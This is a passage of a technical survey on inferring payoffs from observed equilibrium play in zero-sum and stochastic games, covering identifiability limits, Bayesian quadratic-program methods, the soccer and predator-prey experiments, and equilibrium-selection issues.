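An observer can therefore lose information by pooling. Suppose half of the records come from row players who always toss a coin and half from row players who always play safe. The pooled strategy has t = 1/4, which leaves a feasible set of dimension 3 that includes the disguised version of matching pennies. If the observer keeps the two groups apart and requires a matrix to explain both, the conditions become mₕ = mₜ = mₛ, dₕ + dₜ = 0 and dₛ = 0. These are four independent equations, so only two dimensions remain. Every feasible matrix then has the form

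| Row's payoff | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | c + k | c − k |
| Row shows tails | c − k | c + k |
| Row plays safe | c | c |

for some numbers c and k. Any two different values of t give the same result. An observer who can tell the matches apart therefore benefits when players choose different equilibria.

### What remains unknown without any selection

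The last two unknowns, c and k, are unrelated to equilibrium selection, since they also appear in ordinary matching pennies, which has only one equilibrium. If both players toss fair coins, the observer can conclude only that row gets c + k when the coins match and c − k when they differ. Row receives c whatever happens, and the size of k is the stake. If k = 0, the players' choices don't affect their payoffs, which is the old degenerate solution plus a constant.

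The sign of k is also unknown. If k is positive, row wants the coins to match, and if k is negative, row wants them to differ. Both players toss fair coins in either case, so the observer cannot determine which player is the matcher, even with unlimited data. The same problem arises in any zero-sum game whose players use all their actions, since every equilibrium condition is then an equation that still holds when the sign of every payoff is reversed.

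The sign matters if the rules change. Suppose the true game is standard matching pennies with row as the matcher, and column must now pay row an extra 1 whenever both show heads. In the new equilibrium, row shows heads 40% of the time. An observer who had the right stake but the wrong sign would expect row to show heads two thirds of the time. Freihaut and Ramponi cite the transfer of rewards to new environments as a reason to infer them instead of copying behaviour, but an observer who can't determine the sign may predict the wrong behaviour in the new environment.

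Larger games leave more unknown. If row has m actions, column has n, and both players use all of them, row's indifference gives m − 1 equations and column's gives n − 1. With mn unknown payoffs, these m + n − 2 equations leave (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1 dimensions undetermined. That is 2 for matching pennies, 5 for a game the size of rock-paper-scissors and 82 for a game with ten actions each. Zero-sum structure helps because both players' conditions constrain the same matrix. In a general-sum game, the same number of equations would constrain two matrices, leaving 6, 14 and 182 dimensions for the same three sizes.

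Freihaut and Ramponi make a similar count for stochastic games with noisy players. The unknown rewards depend on the state and both players' actions, while each policy depends only on the state and one player's own action, so there are too few conditions to determine the rewards. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that assuming a zero-sum game does not by itself supply enough conditions. The observer needs more information or restrictions, such as a prior belief about the payoffs or a known formula for them with few parameters.

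Actions that a player never takes are even less constrained. Each adds only an inequality that limits its average payoff against the opponent's observed strategy. If row always plays safe while column plays heads and tails with equal probability, showing heads could pay row 1,000 against heads and −1,000 against tails, or the reverse, or 0 against both, and the observed play would be an equilibrium in all three cases.

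### Reward changes in stochastic games

A stochastic game has all of these ambiguities in every state, because the observer can construct feasible rewards one state at a time. In each state s, the observer chooses any payoff matrix Q(s) for which the strategies observed in that state are optimal, and lets V(s) be the value of that matrix. The entries of Q(s) are total payoffs, including whatever the players expect later. To get the immediate reward, the observer subtracts the discounted value of the next state:

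r(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

Every reward that explains the observed policies has this form, so the dimensions for the separate states add up. A state that is a copy of the safe-option game contributes 3, 4 or 5 dimensions, depending on how the row player plays there.

This construction also shows how rewards can change without affecting behaviour. Take any reward that explains the policies, choose a number φ(s) for each state, and add

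φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) φ(s′)

to row's reward, while subtracting the same amount from column's. Every entry of Q(s) then rises by φ(s), so the optimal strategies in each state stay the same. This change is known as potential-based shaping. For example, row might receive a bonus of 1 in a certain state but pay 0.9 on the move that leads there. With γ = 0.9, the charge and the discounted bonus cancel. Only the value of starting in that state changes, and no choice made during the game affects where it starts.

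The soccer game used by Lin and colleagues has 800 states, so the observer would have 800 free numbers of this kind if rewards could depend on the state and both players' actions. An observer who knew that rewards depended only on the state could rule out most of these changes, because the amount subtracted for moving into a state generally depends on the actions that lead there.

Freihaut and Ramponi obtain the same free term, V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for pure equilibria in games with any number of players, and subtract any nonnegative penalty when a player deviates alone. As printed, their formula also fixes a player's rewards when the opponents depart from their observed actions. This must be a slip, since it would exclude the true payoffs in their own Stag Hunt example, where each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Under the printed formula, both outcomes would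 have to pay the same. The formula is correct if it applies only while the opponents keep to their observed actions and the rewards for other outcomes are unrestricted.

### Which strategy sets can solve a game

Game theorists studied a closely related inverse problem long before inverse reinforcement learning. In *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949, printed in 1950) asked which pairs of strategy sets can be exactly the two players' optimal strategies in some zero-sum game. Their observer would know all the optimal strategies of both players, whereas an ordinary observer sees only one strategy from each.

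Their main condition is that the number of essential actions minus the dimension of the set of optimal strategies must be the same for both players. An action is essential if at least one optimal strategy uses it. In the safe-option game, row has three essential actions and a one-dimensional set of optimal strategies, since t can vary. Column has two essential actions and a single optimal strategy, so its set has dimension zero. Both differences are 2. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, credits Gale and Sherman with reaching the result independently, and they also published it in 1950.

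Shapley (1951), in *On Determining the Full Set of Solutions of a Finite Game*, shows that if the value of the game is not zero, the common number is the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of the payoff matrix restricted to essential actions. If the value is zero, adding a nonzero constant to every payoff makes the result apply. Each independent row or column removes one degree of freedom from the opponent's optimal strategies, and a matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns.

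If each player has only one optimal strategy, the condition requires both to use the same number of actions. An observer who sees one equilibrium can therefore sometimes tell that there are others. If row uses all three actions and column uses two, the game must have more than one equilibrium, whatever its payoffs. The same is true if row always plays the safe action while column tosses a fair coin between two actions. If row instead tosses a fair coin between the other two actions, both players use two actions, and the observer cannot tell whether the equilibrium is unique. The true game has many equilibria, but if the safe action paid −0.2, the same behaviour would be the only equilibrium.

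Lin and colleagues assume that the minimax solution is unique. Under that assumption, an observer of the safe-option game with t = 1/4 would have no acceptable payoff matrix. But the assumption is less restrictive than this example suggests. Shapley and colleagues prove that, among payoff matrices of a given size, those with a unique solution form an open and dense set. So a unique solution remains unique after any small enough change in the payoffs, and every game is arbitrarily close to one with a unique solution. For instance, if the safe action paid 0.2 against heads and 0.1 against tails, the game would have only one equilibrium. Row would play safe with probability 20/21 and show tails otherwise, and column would show heads with probability 3/7.

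How reassuring this is depends on where the payoffs come from. The safe-option game has many equilibria because sitting out always yields exactly the value of the game. Such a tie is unlikely if the payoffs measure many small effects, but it arises naturally when the rules let a player opt out of a fair game for a payoff of zero.

The dimension condition is also nearly sufficient. Shapley and colleagues show how to construct a matrix for any pair of convex sets with finitely many corners that satisfies it, provided the players have enough additional actions that they never use in equilibrium. Some limits on a player's optimal strategies occur where the probability of an action reaches zero. Each of the others requires an unused action that the opponent would start to use if the player went past the limit.

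When the safe action always pays 0.2, for example, column's optimal probability of heads must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because row would profit by showing heads above 0.6 and tails below 0.4. An observer who saw column's full range of optimal strategies could therefore learn something about these two actions even though row never takes them, but would learn much less from seeing only one of those strategies.

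Even an observer who knew all the optimal strategies would not know the payoffs. Let g be one less than the common number in the dimension condition. Shapley and colleagues fill a g-by-g block with the identity matrix and calculate the other payoffs for essential actions from it, but they remark that any invertible block would work. The construction also works for any value of the game, so there are g² free numbers in addition to the value. In the safe-option game g is 1, so there are two free numbers, which correspond to k and c. The block must be invertible, so k cannot be zero. The observer could therefore reject the zero matrix, because it would make every strategy optimal, but would still not know the stake or which player is the matcher.

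### New equilibria under the inferred reward

The remaining ambiguity can be harmful if the observer uses the inferred reward to train a player. Freihaut and Ramponi measure this harm with what they call the Nash imitation gap. The observer infers a reward from one equilibrium and then computes an equilibrium of the game with that reward. The gap is the most that any player could gain under the true payoffs by deviating from this new equilibrium, so it is zero if the new strategies are also an equilibrium of the true game.

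Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the observer knows the equilibrium exactly and chooses a reward that is not constant. A loss of this size is comparable to losing a fixed amount in every round forever. With γ = 0.9, losing 1 per round adds up to 10. The loss arises because the inferred reward can have equilibria that the true game lacks, as in the Stag Hunt. In their general-sum example, the players' first actions decide which of three other states the game enters. They also ran an experiment on a Stag Hunt version of this game and found that the recovered rewards created new equilibria that players could exploit under the true payoffs.

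Training on a feasible reward can also produce an exploitable strategy in a zero-sum game. Suppose the players repeat the safe-option game forever, and the observer sees row always play safe while column tosses a fair coin. One feasible reward gives row 0 for playing safe. If row shows either side of the coin instead, row gets 1 when column shows heads and −1 when column shows tails. Always showing tails is optimal for column under this reward, so a column player trained on it might do that. In the true game, row could then show tails and win 1 in every round. The gap is 1/(1 − γ), the same order as in the general-sum example.

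Interchangeability does not prevent this loss, because it applies only to equilibria of the same game. Column's new strategy is optimal under the inferred payoffs but not under the true ones. The observer would have avoided the loss by keeping column's observed strategy, the fair coin, which is optimal in the true game against any opponent.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition of the feasible set, which includes a reward only if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. They acknowledge that this definition is hard to use because computing even one equilibrium of a general-sum game is intractable. An observer who does not know the rewards also cannot compute the true equilibria and would have to see players use them.

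That is more realistic in a one-move zero-sum game, where each player has finitely many corner strategies and the observer needs to see each one only once, against any opponent who is also playing optimally. In the safe-option game, an observer who sees row always play safe in one match and always toss a coin in another can narrow the possibilities to the matrices described by c and k. As long as k is not zero, these all have the same optimal strategies as the true game, so a player trained on any of them would play optimally even if the observer had the stake or the sign wrong.

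## Bayesian inference from minimax play

Many rewards explain the same play, so an observer who wants a single answer needs a further criterion. The first method for zero-sum stochastic games, by Lin and colleagues, uses a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes the observer's beliefs before seeing any play. The method returns the feasible reward with the highest prior density.

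### From observed policies to a quadratic program

The method assumes an unusually well-informed observer, who knows both players' policies in every state, all the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. Only the reward is unknown. Because the game is zero-sum, a single vector r covers both players, with one entry for each state and pair of actions. The paper's soccer game has 800 states, and in each state the player with the ball has six actions (four moves, standing still and shooting) and the other player has five, so r has 24,000 unknown entries.

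The method first writes everything the players care about as a linear function of r. Let B be the matrix that averages the rewards in each state over the observed strategies, so that Br lists row's expected immediate reward in each state. Let G contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under those strategies. The value V of each state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = Br + γGV, which gives

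V = (I − γG)⁻¹Br.

If P contains the transition probabilities for every state and pair of actions, the continuation payoffs are

Q = r + γPV = Dr, where D = I + γP(I − γG)⁻¹B.

The observer knows every matrix here, so Q is linear in r. The minimax conditions then become linear inequalities. Let Bᵢ be the averaging matrix when row always takes action i and column plays as observed, and let Bʲ be the one when column always takes action j and row plays as observed. The observed policies are minimax if and only if, for every i and j,

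(Bᵢ − B)Dr ≤ 0 and (Bʲ − B)Dr ≥ 0.

The row player cannot raise their payoff by switching to any single action, and the column player cannot lower that payoff by switching to any single action. These conditions give 11 inequalities in each state of the soccer game, or 8,800 in total.

Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which has a mean μ, the observer's best guess at each reward, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain each guess is and which errors are likely to occur together. The density is highest where the exponent is smallest, so the estimate solves

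minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) subject to the inequalities above.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably, and it has a single solution whenever Σ is invertible. When rewards depend only on the state, the program simplifies to one unknown per state, because an action then matters only for the state it leads to.

The method returns the feasible reward nearest to the prior mean, with distance defined by Σ. If the observed play is an equilibrium under the prior mean, the method returns the prior mean itself. A zero-mean prior therefore always gives the zero reward, regardless of the covariance or how well the play is observed.

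### A one-state example

The program for the safe-option game is small enough to solve by hand. Because the game has only one state, the value of future play adds the same amount to every entry of Q and cancels from the inequalities, so the discount factor doesn't matter.

Suppose column tosses a fair coin, and row plays heads and tails a quarter of the time each and safe half the time. Under the observer's prior mean, row receives 1 if both show heads and 0 otherwise. The observer treats the six payoffs as independent and equally uncertain. As before, let m be an action's average payoff against a fair coin, and d its payoff against heads minus its payoff against tails. For heads, tails and safe, in that order, the prior mean has averages (1/2, 0, 0) and differences (1, 0, 0). The inequalities require that the three averages be equal and that dₕ + dₜ + 2dₛ = 0.

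The squared distance from the prior mean splits into a part for the averages and a part for the differences, so the observer can solve for them separately. The nearest equal averages are 1/6 each. For the differences, the observer subtracts from the prior mean's differences the multiple of (1, 1, 2) that makes the left-hand side of their condition zero, which gives (5/6, −1/6, −1/3). The fourth column of the table shows the resulting payoffs. Each cell gives row's payoff against heads, then against tails.

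| Row's action | True payoffs | Prior mean | Estimate with independent payoffs | Estimate with linked safe payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.58, −0.25 | 0.45, −0.05 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.25 | −0.05, 0.45 |
| Safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The observed play is an equilibrium under this estimate, but so are many other pairs of strategies. For example, it is also optimal for row to show heads with probability 1/6 and tails with probability 5/6. A row player who did this in the true game would lose an average of 2/3 per round to a column player who always showed heads.

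Now suppose the observer also believes that the safe action has the same payoff whatever column does, but doesn't know what that payoff is. The observer can express this belief with a covariance matrix that makes the two safe payoffs perfectly correlated. Then dₛ must be 0, so dₜ = −dₕ, and the program returns the last column. The prior mean is as wrong as before, and the typical error in a payoff falls only from 0.66 to 0.64. But the estimate now has the same optimal strategies as the true game, so a player trained on it would play optimally.

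### What the likelihood assumes about selection

Lin and colleagues need a likelihood to present the program as Bayesian inference. They first suppose that the players draw a minimax pair uniformly at random. Every minimax pair under r then has the same probability, and a normalising constant K(r) makes the probabilities add up to 1. K(r) depends on r because some rewards have more minimax pairs than others.

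Since a player with two optimal strategies has a continuum of them, K(r) can be a count only when there is a single minimax pair. Otherwise the uniform draw has to be a density, and the inference then depends on equilibrium selection. An observer who sees only actions might watch row play heads once, tails once and safe twice in four rounds. The candidates are the true safe-option game and the disguised version of matching pennies, in which row's heads and tails together act as one side of the penny and safe as the other. Column tosses a fair coin in both games, so the observer can tell them apart only by row's actions.

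In the safe-option game, which is the true one, row's four actions have probability t²(1 − 2t)² in the order observed. If row draws t uniformly between 0 and 1/2, this probability averages 1/120. In the disguised game, row plays safe half the time and may split the other half between heads and tails in any proportion. If row draws that proportion uniformly, the same actions have an average probability of 1/96, so the disguised game is 1.25 times as likely as the true one. But if row players in the safe-option game always choose t = 1/4, the actions have probability 1/64 in that game, and the true game is 1.5 times as likely as the disguised one. If they always play safe, the observed actions are impossible in the true game, so the observation rules it out.

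Both games have value 0 in every equilibrium, but this unique value does not determine a likelihood. The answer still depends on how players choose among the equilibria, as it did for the two drivers.

Lin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the minimax pair is unique, which makes K(r) equal to 1. The likelihood is then 1 if the observed policies are minimax under r and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood restricts it to the feasible set, and the quadratic program finds the most probable reward in that set.

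However, the program does not enforce the assumption that the equilibrium is unique. Its inequalities require the observed policies to be minimax but allow other minimax policies too, so it accepts even the zero reward, under which every policy is minimax. Both estimates in the worked example also violate the assumption, because no reward with a unique equilibrium can explain the play observed there.

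Requiring the equilibrium to be unique would not always help, even when some rewards meet that requirement. In matching pennies with a zero-mean prior, some rewards would be feasible but none would be best. Halving all the payoffs keeps the equilibrium unique and raises the prior density, so the observer could always improve the estimate by shrinking it further. The estimate could never reach zero, because every strategy pair would then be an equilibrium.

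The program is easier to defend as a way of choosing among feasible rewards than as inference from a model of how players behave. Under the first reading, it needs no assumption about how players select an equilibrium, because it only tests whether the observed policies are one. However, the density it maximises then no longer measures how probable a reward is given the players' behaviour.

### The soccer experiment

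Lin and colleagues tested the method on a soccer game between players A and B on a 4-by-5 grid. Each player tries to carry the ball into one of two goal squares at the opponent's end, or to shoot from a distance. If the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. After a goal or a missed shot, they return to their starting positions and one of them gets the ball at random. A companion paper by Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, lists the probability of a successful shot from each square. This probability is 1 on the goal squares and falls through 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0 in the far corners.

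The observer was given complete minimax policies, computed with a discount factor of 0.9. The experiments tested six priors, which combine three means with two covariance matrices. The weak mean gives A 0.8 points whenever A has the ball and −0.8 whenever B has it. The median mean gives a point for having the ball in any of the four squares at the relevant end, and half a point for a shot from anywhere. The strong mean is the same except that it replaces the four squares with the two real goal squares.

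Under the weak covariance matrix, all rewards are independent. The strong one encodes the beliefs that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands and that all other actions in a state earn the same reward. These beliefs make many rewards perfectly correlated, so Σ has no inverse, and 0.0001 is added to its diagonal to make it invertible.

The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the 40 inferred shot probabilities, one per square for each player. The second column, calculated from the companion paper's list of shot probabilities, shows roughly how wrong the prior mean is before the observer sees any play.

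| Prior mean | Error of the mean alone | Error with weak covariance | Error with strong covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | about 0.5 | 0.4535 | 0.0671 |
| Median | about 0.3 | 0.2169 | 0.0387 |
| Strong | about 0.3 | 0.2058 | 0.0259 |

With the weakest prior, complete knowledge of both policies hardly improves on the initial guess. With the same poor mean but the strong covariance, the error falls to about a seventh of its initial value, well below the error with the best mean and independent rewards. With the median mean and strong covariance, the method also identifies which of the four squares at each end are the real goals.

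To test the learned rewards in play, a new player, C, computed a minimax policy from them and faced B, who knew the true rewards. They played 10,000 rounds at each of three new settings of the probability that the ball changes hands. C would win about half of the decided games with the true rewards, and won 19% to 23% by acting at random. With the strong covariance, C won between 49% and 51% whichever mean the prior used. With the weak covariance, C won about 36% to 39% using the median and strong means, apart from one result of 49%, and 0% at every setting using the weak mean.

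A player that loses every decided game does worse than one acting at random. This is probably because the weak mean makes possession valuable in itself, and a player who keeps the ball and never tries to score can't win. At 0.8 points per round, keeping the ball forever is worth 8, whereas scoring leaves the next possession to chance.

### Why the covariance mattered more than the mean

The observed policies constrain combinations of rewards but don't determine most individual rewards. When the rewards are independent, each estimate stays close to its prior guess unless an inequality requires it to change. A shot by A from a given square appears in 100 entries of r, one for each combination of B's 20 positions and five actions, and the observer has to estimate all of them.

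The strong covariance makes these 100 entries a single unknown. It reduces the 24,000 rewards to at most 840 separate quantities, with one chance of success for each player in each square and one reward per state for everything else. Every state in which A might shoot from that square now provides evidence about the same number, and that evidence can correct a poor initial guess. The linked safe payoffs in the one-state example worked the same way.

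Some shot probabilities remain hard to infer because the players rarely take those shots. When the ball changes hands less often, players do better to dribble. If a player loses the ball in only 20% of collisions, that player can reach the goal with a probability of at least about 0.41, according to the authors, and so never shoots from a square where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. The observer learns only that those shots are not worth taking. The inferred shot probabilities became less accurate as the authors lowered the probability of losing the ball.

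The experiment supports the conclusion that the covariance matters more than the mean, but the comparison gives the covariance an advantage. The strong covariance encodes two beliefs about the game's structure that are exactly true, whereas even the strong mean is wrong about most shots. None of the six priors links rewards that actually differ. The strong covariance would do so if a nearby defender made a shot harder, and it would then push the estimates for shots with quite different chances of success towards a single number.

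The mean is also necessary, because with a zero mean the inference would return the zero reward even with the strong covariance. Every shot probability would then be 0, an error of about 0.52.

### Treating the opponent as part of the environment

Since the observer knows both policies, they can also use single-agent inference by folding B's policy into the transition probabilities and treating A as the only agent in a fixed environment. If this worked well, there would be little reason to model the game. Lin and colleagues tested this approach in the companion paper, using a Gaussian prior and a quadratic program of the same kind.

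The single-agent program keeps the inequalities for A's actions but drops those for B's. It also infers a reward for each of A's actions averaged over what B does. In the safe-option game, that average is 0 for all three of row's actions when column plays heads and tails with equal probability. Even a perfect single-agent estimate would therefore make every row strategy look equally good, including always showing heads.

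The first comparison used a version of soccer without shooting, where rewards depend only on the state. With the weak mean and independent rewards, the two-player method came visibly closer to the true rewards than the single-agent method. The second comparison allowed shooting and used the strong covariance with each of the three means. A and B played 5,000 rounds at each setting, A with a minimax policy based on the single-agent estimate and B with one based on the two-player estimate.

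| Prior mean | B's share of decided games, ball never changes hands | Ball changes hands with probability 0.6 | Ball always changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 77.13% | 63.23% | 62.30% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two evenly matched players would each win about half the time, so the two-player method has a clear advantage. The size of that advantage is harder to interpret, because the single-agent method did better with the median mean than with the more accurate strong mean, and the paper does not explain why. The paper speculates that the single-agent method fails because it cannot fully capture the equilibrium information. The safe-option game suggests that it fails because averaging over the opponent's actions erases the payoffs that make randomising necessary.

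The journal version added a comparison with two existing methods, probably the two benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' later general-sum paper. One of those is the single-agent program. Reddy and colleagues developed the other in 2012. It infers one player's reward at a time by looking for a reward that makes the observed policy better than each single action by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. The method suits players who have one clearly best action. A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in the mix, so the margin is zero in that state under every feasible reward.

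The soccer game also seems to have changed. Wang and Klabjan describe the experiments as using grids of 4 by 5 or 5 by 5 squares, where the chance of scoring depends on the attacker's distance from both the defender and the goal. The 2014 game did not have the 5 by 5 grid, and the distance to the defender did not affect the chance of scoring.

### Using more than the most probable reward

Even with a correct likelihood, acting on the single most probable reward can fail to maximise the expected payoff. Martin and Sandholm illustrate this in *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation* with a player who must choose between two actions. The player thinks there is a 60% chance that the first pays 1 and the second 0, and a 40% chance that the first pays 0 and the second 2. The first action is better under the most probable rewards, but its expected payoff is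 0.6, while the second's is 0.8.

The observer draws many candidate games from the posterior, the distribution over games after seeing the play, and computes the policy with the best average payoff across them, assuming that the opponent plays a best response in each. In matching pennies with a zero-mean prior, all payoffs are zero in the most probable game, so every strategy does equally well in it. Averaging over the posterior solves this problem because the posterior also contains games in which the row player wants the coins to match and games in which the row player wants them to differ. Only playing heads and tails with equal probability gives the best average guarantee across these games.

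Martin and Sandholm tested the approach on random games with three states, three actions per player and ten time steps, after the observer had watched ten episodes. It outperformed both imitation and the optimal policy for the most probable game. It also outperformed them when recommending a policy for a modified game with all the rewards reversed, where imitating the original players is no use.

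Martin and Sandholm also drop the assumption that the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities. Lin and colleagues had noted that an observer is more likely to see individual actions, and that the players' mixed strategies should then be treated as unobserved variables linking rewards to actions. This brings back the likelihood problem. When the players are in Nash equilibrium, Martin and Sandholm solve a linear program for each candidate game and use the resulting strategies to calculate the probability of the observed actions. If a candidate game has several equilibria, the selection rule is to use whichever one the solver returns.

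Such ties have probability zero under a continuous prior over all the payoffs, but excluding them can make the observed play impossible under almost every candidate game. Almost every payoff matrix with three actions for row and two for column has a unique solution, in which row uses at most two actions. If the row player in the safe-option game shows heads once, shows tails once and sits out once, almost every candidate therefore rules out that play, including games arbitrarily close to the true one. The random games in their experiments avoid this problem because the players are noisy and take every action with positive probability.

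## Inference from imperfect or incomplete demonstrations

Lin and colleagues' quadratic program assumes that both players act optimally and that the observer knows their policies in every state. Real players make mistakes, and a record of their matches contains only the states the players reached. Wang and Klabjan addressed suboptimal play in 2018. They thought hardly anyone would believe that Go players have found a Nash equilibrium, but expected experts to do nearly as well as equilibrium players.

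### Shrinking a performance gap

In their setting, the reward depends only on the state, so the row player receives R(s) and the column player receives −R(s). The observer knows the transition probabilities and has a list of observations, each a state and the actions the two experts took there. The observations can come from different matches.

For a candidate reward R, let x\* and y\* be equilibrium strategies for row and column, and let v be the value. Let xᴱ and yᴱ be the experts' strategies, and let u(x, y) be row's expected discounted payoff under R. An expert can't do better than the value against an equilibrium opponent, so

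u(x\*, yᴱ) ≥ v ≥ u(xᴱ, y\*).

The first difference is what column's expert loses by not playing optimally, and the second is what row's expert loses. Wang and Klabjan choose the reward that minimises the sum of the two,

u(x\*, yᴱ) − u(xᴱ, y\*),

averaged over states. The sum is zero if both experts are optimal under R. Otherwise, the method favours rewards under which the experts' mistakes cost little.

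The algorithm uses neural networks to represent the strategies and the reward, and it alternates between two steps. The policy step looks for an equilibrium under the current reward. It trains each player's network against an opponent trained only to exploit it, and the opponent gets 90 of every 100 updates. Wang and Klabjan prove that the payoff a player can guarantee has no local maximum below the global one, so small improvements can't get stuck at a suboptimal strategy. The proof applies to strategies stored as tables of probabilities and doesn't extend to neural networks.

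After every 1,000 policy updates, the algorithm estimates how much best-responding opponents could still gain against the current strategies. If the total is below 3, it updates the reward 20 times. Each update simulates play from a recorded state and adjusts the rewards along the way to shrink the gap, holding the equilibrium strategies fixed.

These simulations require an expert's action in each state, which the record may not contain. Wang and Klabjan therefore take only the expert's first action from the record and use the equilibrium strategies after that. This measures how much value the expert loses through a single mistake. If no action by the expert loses more than d in any state, the expert's whole strategy loses at most d/(1 − γ), or 10d with their discount factor of 0.9. But the limit d must hold in every state the expert would reach against an equilibrium opponent, and the record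 contains states that the experts reached against each other.

A reward of zero in every state would get a perfect score, so a penalty blocks it by pushing the variance of the reward across states towards a fixed positive number.

Even with the penalty, many mistakes do not affect the gap. Suppose the row expert in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time. An opponent could win 0.4 per round on average by always showing tails, but the expert still earns an average of 0 against the equilibrium opponent, who plays each side half the time. Under every candidate reward whose equilibrium uses all the actions, the gap is zero whatever the experts did, so how often they chose each action provides no evidence for one such reward over another. Methods that treat noise as part of the equilibrium do use these frequencies.

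### The chasing game

Wang and Klabjan tested the method on a game in which two predators chase two prey on a 5-by-5 grid. One player controls both predators and the other controls both prey, so each player has 25 actions, and the game has 390,625 states. The predators' reward is minus the distance from the more remote prey to its nearest predator. The predators do badly if they both chase the same prey, because the other can run away.

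The authors computed equilibrium policies for the true reward and then added mistakes. Each of the four animals deviated from its intended move with probability 5%, 10% or 20%, usually by turning 90 degrees. At the highest rate, all four moved as intended 41% of the time. Each set of demonstrations contained 32,000 sequences of ten steps.

The penalty in this experiment had three parts. The first kept the average reward near zero, the second kept the variance near 5, and the third favoured rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey rises. The third part also fixed the sign of the reward, since the observer assumes from the start that predators want to be close to prey.

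The comparison included the quadratic program and the method by Reddy and colleagues, both adapted to neural networks. The policies from each method played against true equilibrium policies in the original game. The table shows how much worse each method's policies did than equilibrium play.

| Rate of mistakes | Predators: gap method | Predators: quadratic program | Predators: Reddy's method | Prey: gap method | Prey: quadratic program | Prey: Reddy's method |
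|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8% | 24.1% | 197.0% | 4.4% | 33.5% | 38.9% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 100.0% | 6.9% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 68.5% | 200.1% | 9.3% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

The rewards from the gap method had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.68 with the true rewards at all three rates. Neither of the other methods exceeded about 0.3.

The predators' results fit the idea that assuming optimal play makes inference less accurate as mistakes become more common. The quadratic program's loss nearly triples between the lowest and highest mistake rates, while the gap method's barely changes. But even with the cleanest data, the quadratic program's rewards have a correlation of only 0.28 with the true ones. This is probably due in part to how Wang and Klabjan adapted the program. The full version would have had about 19.5 million constraints, so they sampled constraints at random,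 replaced them with penalties of a fixed size, and inferred the values of the states before the rewards.

It is also unclear how much of the gap method's success comes from the penalty. After 20,000 iterations, while the demonstrations still had little influence, the prey ran to opposite corners and the predators stayed on the diagonal between them, as they would if only the average distance mattered. The final policies differed, so the method did learn from the demonstrations. However, the paper doesn't report how well average distance correlates with the true reward, which would show how much of the method's correlation the penalty could produce alone.

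The mistakes in the experiment were also random. Real experts may make the same mistake every time, for example by always sending both predators after the nearer prey. An observer would find it much harder to tell such a habit from a preference.

### When the choice of equilibrium matters

Wang and Klabjan's claim that multiple equilibria do no harm is correct for the value v, but the gap also depends on how an equilibrium strategy performs against an expert. If column's expert is optimal, u(x\*, yᴱ) equals v for every optimal x\*, because equilibria are interchangeable. If the expert makes mistakes, some of row's optimal strategies may gain more from those mistakes than others. So the claim holds when experts are optimal, as earlier methods assume, but not for the imperfect experts this method is meant for.

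The following example is an original calculation.

| Row's payoff | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 0 | 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 0 | 2 |

Column should always play left, which holds row to 0. Row can't get less than 0 by any strategy, so the value is 0 and every row strategy is optimal. Now suppose that column's expert plays right by mistake with probability ε. If the equilibrium row strategy plays bottom with probability b, the expert loses

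ε(1 − b) + 2εb = ε(1 + b).

This gap ranges from ε to 2ε, depending on which equilibrium the algorithm finds. A rival reward with a gap of 1.5ε would look worse than this one if the algorithm's equilibrium gives a gap of ε, and better if it gives 2ε.

The choice also affects how the algorithm changes the reward. To reduce the loss from the mistake, the algorithm lowers the top-right payoff in proportion to ε(1 − b) and the bottom-right payoff in proportion to εb. If the policy step returns top, only the top-right payoff falls, and if it returns bottom, only the bottom-right payoff falls. Wang and Klabjan assign rewards to states, but the example still applies if each pair of actions leads to a different state.

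Exact ties like this are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. If top's payoff against left were 0.001, top would be row's only optimal strategy and the gap would be 0.999ε. If bottom's payoff were 0.001 instead, the gap would be 1.999ε. A tiny change in the payoffs roughly doubles the gap. The policy step accepts approximate equilibria, so it may not distinguish the two cases.

The effect is proportional to ε, so it is small if mistakes are rare and the payoffs for exploiting them are similar. But if the bottom-right payoff were 100, the gap could be anywhere from ε to 100ε.

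An observer could avoid the dependence on selection by measuring how much each expert would lose to a best-responding opponent instead of an equilibrium one:

max over x of u(x, yᴱ) − min over y of u(xᴱ, y).

No equilibrium strategy appears in this formula. In the example, column's expert always contributes 2ε. The measure also detects the expert who shows heads 70% of the time, and it is a convex function of the reward, which makes it easier to minimise. But the observer would need to know what the experts do in every situation that a best-responding opponent might bring about. And if the candidate rewards are flexible enough, the observer can reduce the measure to zero by choosing a reward that makes the experts' mistakes optimal.

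### A kink in the value

Selection can also matter for the value itself when an algorithm needs to know how the value changes with the payoffs. For instance, an observer who knew the players' average winnings might adjust a candidate reward until its value matched them, using the slope of the value with respect to the payoffs at each step.

Mills found a formula for this slope in 1956. If A is the payoff matrix and the payoffs change by δB for a small positive δ, the value changes at the rate

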